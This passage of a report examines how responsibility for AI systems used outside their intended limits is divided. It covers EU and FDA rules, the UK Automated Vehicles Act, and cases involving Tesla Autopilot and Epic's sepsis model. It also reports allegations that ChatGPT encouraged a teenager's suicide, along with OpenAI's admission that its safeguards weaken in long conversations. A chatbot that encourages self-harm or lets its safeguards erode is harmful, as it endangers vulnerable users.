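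Schnurr also shows how a shift can arise without anyone changing a system's purpose. In a hypothetical hospital, one program scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses the score to adjust how readily it sounds an alarm on the ward. Following a plan declared in advance, the first program's developer recalibrates it on more recent patients, which improves its accuracy. If the update moves some patients from the high-risk group to the low-risk one, the second program will sound alarms for them less readily. The second program is unchanged, but it now receives a different distribution of scores from the one its developer tested. Neither developer has clearly made a substantial modification, and Schnurr asks the Commission to explain who should be responsible. The same question arises when AI agents end up performing a high-risk task, such as ranking staff, while pursuing a broader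 goal.

### Medical devices in the United States

In American law, a medical device's intended use depends on the company's conduct as well as the label. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule defines intended use by the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the device's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from advertisements, salespeople's remarks, the design of the device and the way the company distributes it. If the maker of the X-ray program labelled it for adults but sent its sales staff to children's hospitals, the FDA could conclude that the company intended the program for children. The agency revised the rule in 2021 to make clear that an authorised device doesn't acquire a new intended use merely because the company knows that doctors use it in other ways.

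Doctors may use a device beyond its label, because federal law bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. A radiologist could therefore run a child's X-ray through a program labeled for adults, and would be accountable for that decision mainly under malpractice law and the hospital's own rules. The rationale is that a trained professional can judge a particular patient's case better than whoever wrote the label. This rationale is weaker for software, because a doctor who prescribes an adult medicine to a child usually knows something about how the drug works, but may have no idea how a neural network will perform on a smaller ribcage.

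US law has a concept similar to foreseeable misuse. When the FDA clears a device as substantially equivalent to one already on sale, it can require a warning about an unlisted use if that use is reasonably likely and could cause harm.

The American system has gone further in letting manufacturers change a device's limits of use by agreement with the regulator. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose the FDA has cleared the X-ray program for two makes of scanner. The plan might allow a third make if the program finds pneumonia in all of 300 new films that show it, which by the rule of three supports a miss rate below 1%. The manufacturer can then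 add the scanner without a new application, but if the program fails the test, films from that scanner stay outside the device's authorised use.

Such a plan sets the test before anyone has seen the results, so the manufacturer can't later change the limits of use to exclude its failures. Under a similar EU rule for systems that continue to learn after sale, changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

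### Self-driving cars in Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government the final decision on whether a car can drive itself. A company applies for authorisation, and the government judges whether the car can travel safely and legally on its own in the places and circumstances the company designed it for, which are in effect its operational design domain. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Once a car is authorised, the company becomes responsible to the regulator for how the car drives.

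The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge*, generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. They must still be fit to take over, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. When the car approaches the end of its range, for example at a motorway exit, it can issue a *transition demand*, which gives the person a set time to take control. If they don't take control in that time, their immunity ends.

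Responsibility here passes from the company to the user at a definite moment after a warning, rather than whenever conditions stop matching the manual. If a car fails to detect that it has left its range, it gives no warning, so the company will usually stay responsible. This gives the company a strong reason to build a car that detects its limits. The approach works better for boundaries that a machine can detect, such as the end of a motorway, than for the unfamiliar inputs that learned detectors often miss.

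Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to wait for experts to settle whether the rain exceeded the car's limits. Parliament also restricted advertising that could lead drivers to think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

The 2024 Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with small trials of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

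### The trouble with a narrow label

A provider can report a lower failure rate without improving the system by narrowing its intended purpose, just as it can by narrowing an operational design domain. If the hiring program's provider writes "Germany only" in the instructions, it can leave errors on Polish applicants out of its figures. Those applicants fare the same as before, but the retailer is now at fault.

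Narrow labels are also useful. A provider that has never tested its program in Poland should say so, and a law that forced it to claim more would lead to either false claims or fewer products. A narrow label does harm when the provider still profits from customers it knows will ignore the label.

Defenders of the EU scheme can point out that it counts marketing as evidence, so the rule covers a provider that says "Germany only" in the manual but "hire anywhere in Europe" on its website. A provider can still avoid the rule by saying "Germany only" everywhere, even if it sells to a retailer with 200 Polish shops.

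The duty to consider foreseeable misuse applies to that provider, but its effect depends on whether authorities accept a warning as enough. Article 9 favours reducing risks through design as far as technically feasible, and a check on the applicant's address is easy to add, so an authority could reasonably insist on one. It would have much more trouble insisting on a design change for a subtler shift, such as German applicants being older than those in the provider's tests.

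Providers must also collect experience from use after sale and feed it into their assessment of risks. This looks promising for medical devices, because a missed pneumonia is often discovered. In hiring, the retailer sees how the people it hired perform but seldom learns that someone it rejected would have been excellent. A retailer that uses the program against the instructions also has little reason to tell the provider. Together, the EU rules make a careless or dishonest narrow label risky, but a consistent one can still move a good deal of responsibility to the deployer.

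### Making the institution justify its claim

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, would put the burden of supporting a claim about a person on whichever institution relies on it. They start from the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 *Puttaswamy* judgment, which recognised privacy as a fundamental right and required the state to show that any interference with it is lawful, has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. They argue that when a measure's benefit depends on an inference about someone, the benefit should count only as far as evidence supports the inference. They propose applying this to private companies too.

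Mukundan and colleagues' main example is an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. The model did well on past employees, and managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The paper separates the employer's case into a forecast of how long someone will stay, a judgment of character, and a claim that automatic rejection improves recruitment. The test results support only the forecast, and only for people like those the company used to hire. If it hired 50 of every 1,000 applicants, its records don't show how long the other 950 would have stayed. An assessor should make the employer drop the claim about diligence and should withhold approval for automatic rejection until there is evidence about the actual applicants and the effects of the policy.

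The employer would present its evidence in a *Validity Case*, a reasoned account of each claim that affects a decision. For each claim, the employer would have to explain what it means, why the data measure it, what could undermine it, why the evidence applies to these people in this setting and how far that evidence can be relied on. It would also have to name who answers challenges and say which changes would require new tests. An assessor could then reach one of four findings.

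| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it |
| The claim makes sense, but the evidence is too weak | Get better evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on it |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow that use only, with monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or a key assumption fails | Stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions |

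The retailer in Poland would probably receive the second finding. Despite the provider's good results in Germany, the retailer could not use the program in Poland until it had evidence about Polish applicants. The provider would still have to supply evidence of what the program can do and where it is known to fail. The Validity Case measures the program against the retailer's own decision, whereas Article 26 measures the retailer's data against the provider's purpose.

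Mukundan and colleagues apply the same standard to chatbots. Writing down a probability distribution over conversations doesn't show that future conversations will follow it. An institution that quotes an average score as a guarantee should therefore say which users and exchanges the tests represent, and why those resemble its own users and exchanges. If it can't, it may still be able to defend a narrower claim based on particular scenarios.

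The proposal would be expensive for small deployers. A chain of five shops is unlikely to employ a statistician, and 200 small retailers might each have to check the same program. Mukundan and colleagues accept that providers can share evidence to reduce this duplication, but insist that shared evidence can't replace a local justification. They also reject any universal accuracy threshold, so assessors would have to decide how much evidence is enough for each claim, and they might disagree. No regulator has yet tried the scheme. Mukundan and colleagues want trials to test whether assessors reach consistent decisions and whether people who challenge a decision get a real remedy.

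## Accidents, hospital audits and lawsuits over use outside the limits

When nobody has to justify a use in advance, disputes about a system's limits tend to emerge after something goes wrong. Three American cases concern a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot, an audit of hospital software that predicts sepsis, and the death of a teenager who had used ChatGPT. In all three, the developer said others had used its product wrongly.

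### A car on the wrong kind of road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

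Tesla itself set the limit by designing Autopilot's steering for highways without cross traffic. It warned drivers about using it elsewhere, but the software still let them switch it on. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash on a Florida highway with cross traffic, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and other carmakers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The board can't force carmakers to follow its recommendations, but Tesla had received this one well before the Key Largo crash.

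Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. The company told Fortune (2025) that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot and that a distracted driver had caused it. The plaintiffs agreed that McGee was distracted but argued that Tesla had designed the car badly. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes their two main theories, that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to its operational design domain and that the car did too little to make sure drivers paid attention.

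In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let these claims go to a jury but dismissed two others, for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. McGee had conceded that he wasn't driving safely, but Bloom wrote that this didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She also let the jury consider whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because they might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen. Any developer that states its system's limits only in the instructions faces a similar problem.

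In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. CBT News reports that Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and another $200 million in punitive damages, shared between them. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant. The verdict suggests that the jury accepted the criticisms of Tesla's design, but we can't tell from a single percentage how much it blamed the missing road restriction and how much the weak checks on drivers.

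The result also depended on who was hurt. Marquette Law School points out that most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver who was 67% responsible for a crash would collect nothing. If McGee had been the one injured, Tesla could have had the same share of the blame for the same design and paid nothing.

Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside, arguing that it would "chill innovation" and harm road safety. Fortune (2025) reported that other carmakers were watching the case because they feared large bills for accidents in which drivers had acted recklessly. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. The case then went to a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida,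 Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The cut would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023) notes that Tesla had won two earlier trials over Autopilot in California, both in 2023. In one, involving a Los Angeles driver named Hsu, Tesla said her hands had been off the wheel and that drivers had to acknowledge the car wasn't autonomous before using Autopilot. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2023) doubted that the jury had fully examined the case. He argued that Tesla knew people would use Autopilot on city streets despite its warnings, and could easily have stopped them because its cars were connected to the company. The other trial concerned a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking,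 and Marquette Law School says the jury readily cleared Tesla.

### A sepsis model and two definitions of sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme immune response to infection that can kill within days, so hospitals want to catch it early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, offered them a model that scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from those without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

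Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and got 0.63. The two figures came from different patients and used different definitions of what the model was supposed to predict.

| | Epic's development | Michigan's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Over 400,000 encounters at three health systems, 2013–2015 | 38,455 hospital stays at one health system, 2018–2019 |
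| What counted as sepsis | Cases billed as sepsis | Public health criteria, or diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs |
| When it began | When a clinician intervened | When the patient met the criteria |
| AUROC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |

A warning is most useful before a doctor has noticed the problem. If a doctor orders antibiotics at 2:00 and the patient's score rises at 2:05, the score mostly reflects what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. A later study of 77,000 adults at Michigan (University of Michigan, 2024) also found that the model looked more accurate when it could use information from tests and treatments for sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.62 over the whole stay but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

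A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that Epic's sepsis model also did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had several conditions at once, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The 2021 audit used different patients and a different definition of sepsis from Epic's, so it can't show how much of the drop from the company's figures came from each.

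At the alert setting the Michigan researchers chose, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients it missed got timely antibiotics anyway.

Epic objected that the threshold was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses. "Each health system needs to set thresholds," it said in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more patients. But the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients regardless of the threshold. The researchers also used a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

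Epic had a better argument about the definition of sepsis. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's objection that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and hadn't calibrated the model to their own patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, largely accepted the point about the definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis, but that billing codes were imprecise and weren't the definition that mattered to hospitals or patients.

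No court divided the blame in this case. Staff spent time on false alarms, and some patients may have received treatment later than they should have. Nobody knows how many, because the model didn't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration and hospitals didn't have to report its failures to any central body.

### Testing moves to the hospital

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can now train the model on their own records, and its target is Sepsis-3, a definition based on signs of infection and organ failure instead of bills. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it to their own patients. The new version performed better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for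 the old version on the same patients.

A hospital can't rely on another hospital's results. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases included in the study, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Results also depend on what testers count as a correct alarm. At Michigan, 13% of the patients flagged at that setting had sepsis at some point in their stay, but staff would have had to check 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours.

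Even the 60% figure applies only within a limit that Epic set. The company advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. The researchers followed this advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the other 70%, it catches only about 42% of all cases. The exclusion is defensible for describing what the model can do, but a doctor who heard only the 60% figure would expect too much.

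The definition of sepsis also still matters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at a group of hospitals in the northeastern US without showing doctors the scores. They then graded it against three official definitions, using the same 198,494 encounters each time.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
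|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The patients and scores were identical in all three rows, so two hospitals could accurately report different AUROCs to their boards, 0.94 and 0.85, for the same software.

The hospitals in this study did much of the work that a developer traditionally does. Epic fixed the model's design and the types of input, while the hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters. In 2024 Epic released a free tool that automates much of the data collection for local tests, according to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024). The tool reduces the work of local testing, but it also makes it easier for a developer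 to say that a hospital should have found the problem itself.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 82% of American hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated the accuracy of at least some of their models, including 71% that had done so for most or all of them. A special committee was accountable for evaluation in 66% of these hospitals and department heads were in 60%, with many hospitals naming both. Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and the figures don't show how thorough the tests were.

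Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test models for accuracy locally. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes an earlier study that found local testing more common among hospitals that built their own models, probably because building and testing models require the same skills. So the hospitals that depend most on a vendor's figures may be the least able to check them. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 health care organisations were using the new version of its software for live predictions, while more than 100 were still using the original.

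### A chatbot's terms of use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Carrier Management (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

OpenAI had set its limit in its contract with users, which required them to follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer reported that the company relied on those terms when it answered the suit in November. Its main defence was that ChatGPT hadn't caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it.

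OpenAI's argument about limits was a fallback. It pleaded that if the harm could be attributed to any cause, it resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. The filing, quoted by Futurism, called this use "unintended" and "unforeseeable", among other labels. Defendants commonly plead every defence they might need at this stage, so OpenAI may not end up relying heavily on the word "unforeseeable".

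It would be hard to defend calling this use unforeseeable. A company that prohibits a use has usually thought of it, and a chatbot that repeatedly refers someone to help must have had some training for such conversations. In August 2025, the month of the lawsuit, OpenAI also said publicly that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. OpenAI was in effect describing a distribution shift that users could easily cause, and users could not learn from a ban on self-harm that a long conversation is riskier than a short one.

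OpenAI published the August statement four months after Adam's death, so it doesn't establish by itself what the company knew in April. It also doesn't show that weakened safeguards caused his death, which OpenAI denies.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's filing "disturbing" and said the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". On this view the terms of use can't set the limits of the product's intended use, because ChatGPT kept responding to uses that broke them. After the suit, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and alerts for parents when it detects possible distress. Those changes suggest that some further precautions were practical, though not that they would have saved Adam.

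No judge or jury had decided which account was right when OpenAI filed its answer. Any later suit over a long conversation could raise the same dispute, because OpenAI's terms and its remark about long conversations apply to many other users.

### What courts ask about foreseeable use

In American product liability law, a company generally can't avoid liability just by proving that a customer broke its rules. Courts also consider whether the company should have expected that kind of use and whether it could reasonably have prevented the harm. California's standard jury instruction on misuse, for example, clears a manufacturer completely only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and was therefore the sole cause of the harm. More ordinary misuse may still reduce what the company has to pay. The EU's AI Act also addresses foreseeable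 misuse, but its rules apply before a sale, while a jury considers a particular injury after it happens.

Knowing how often a use occurs isn't enough to answer these questions. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers use a steering system on unsuitable roads for one mile in every 1,000. A random sample of 500 miles, taken to compare actual driving with the intended conditions, would probably include none of those miles. But if the company's cars cover ten million miles a day, about 10,000 will be on unsuitable roads, and the company could hardly call that unforeseeable.

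The reverse can also happen. Enough records will reveal even a tiny shift, such as the difference of one percentage point in the share of women at two hospitals mentioned earlier. If nobody had reason to expect this shift to affect the software, a court might find that the developer couldn't have foreseen the harm, even if the shift itself was certain.

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rule of thumb that a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose that software to block the steering system on unsuitable roads would cost $5 million and prevent two deaths on average, and that a court values each death at $10 million. The expected harm is $20 million, so the company should have installed the block. If the block would prevent only 0.1 deaths on average, the expected harm is $1 million and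 the company could reasonably have left it out. The result depends on how often people stray outside the limits, but also on the severity of the harm and the cost of stopping them, neither of which is part of a density ratio.

Juries seldom have figures this clear, and they can divide blame, whereas a guarantee either covers a journey or doesn't. McGee's journey was outside the conditions for which Tesla had designed Autopilot. The jury found him mostly to blame but still made Tesla pay. A developer can therefore be held responsible for harm even when the input was out of distribution under its guarantee.

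This hurts developers that act in good faith. After an accident, almost any mistake looks predictable, and a company that studies how people misuse its product creates evidence that it foresaw the misuse. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* connects the Benavides case to an old question in product liability about how far companies have to go to make their products foolproof. Blocking use outside the limits can also do harm. If a steering system makes inattentive drivers safer even on roads it wasn't designed for, switching it off there could cause more crashes than it prevents. Finding out would take data on many journeys with and without the system, which a trial about one crash doesn't provide.

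Epic would have had little success claiming it couldn't foresee the use of its model at Michigan, a customer with the kind of patients that large university hospitals treat. It would be harder to decide who could best have prevented the failures. Epic knew how it had defined sepsis, and the hospital had the records needed to test whether that definition worked for its patients. The second version requires both parties to contribute, which may have made it harder to predict how blame would be divided in future.

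### Disputes that leave no record

These cases can't show how often people use AI systems outside their limits, or how often harm follows. A driver who uses Autopilot on an unsuitable road and gets home safely has no reason to sue, so court records include the accidents but not the safe trips needed to calculate a failure rate.

The three cases are not typical, even among disputes. Fortune notes that suits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement, and outsiders can seldom learn from a settlement how a jury would have divided the blame. Many hospitals never publish their tests, so a model that worked as advertised may attract less attention than one that failed. All three cases are American, and a country with different rules on damages could divide the costs quite differently on the same facts.

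Another jury could divide fault differently from the 67–33 split between the driver and Tesla in Benavides, even for a similar crash. An appeals court's reasoning would carry more weight with other judges, but the court might rule only on the punitive damages and not decide how far Tesla had to go to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.
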